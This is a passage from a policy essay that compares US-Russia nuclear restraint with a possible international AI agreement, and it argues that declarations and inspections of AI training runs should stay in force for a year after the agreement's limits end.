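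Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, but Beijing refuses limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

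Informal restraint between Washington and Moscow is possible partly because each can roughly count the other's missiles and respond to an increase. Governments would find such restraint much harder to sustain after an AI agreement lapsed, because they could not see one another's training runs. An AI agreement should therefore keep its declarations and inspections in force for at least a year after its limits end, so that negotiators have time to replace the limits while governments can still check one another's activity.
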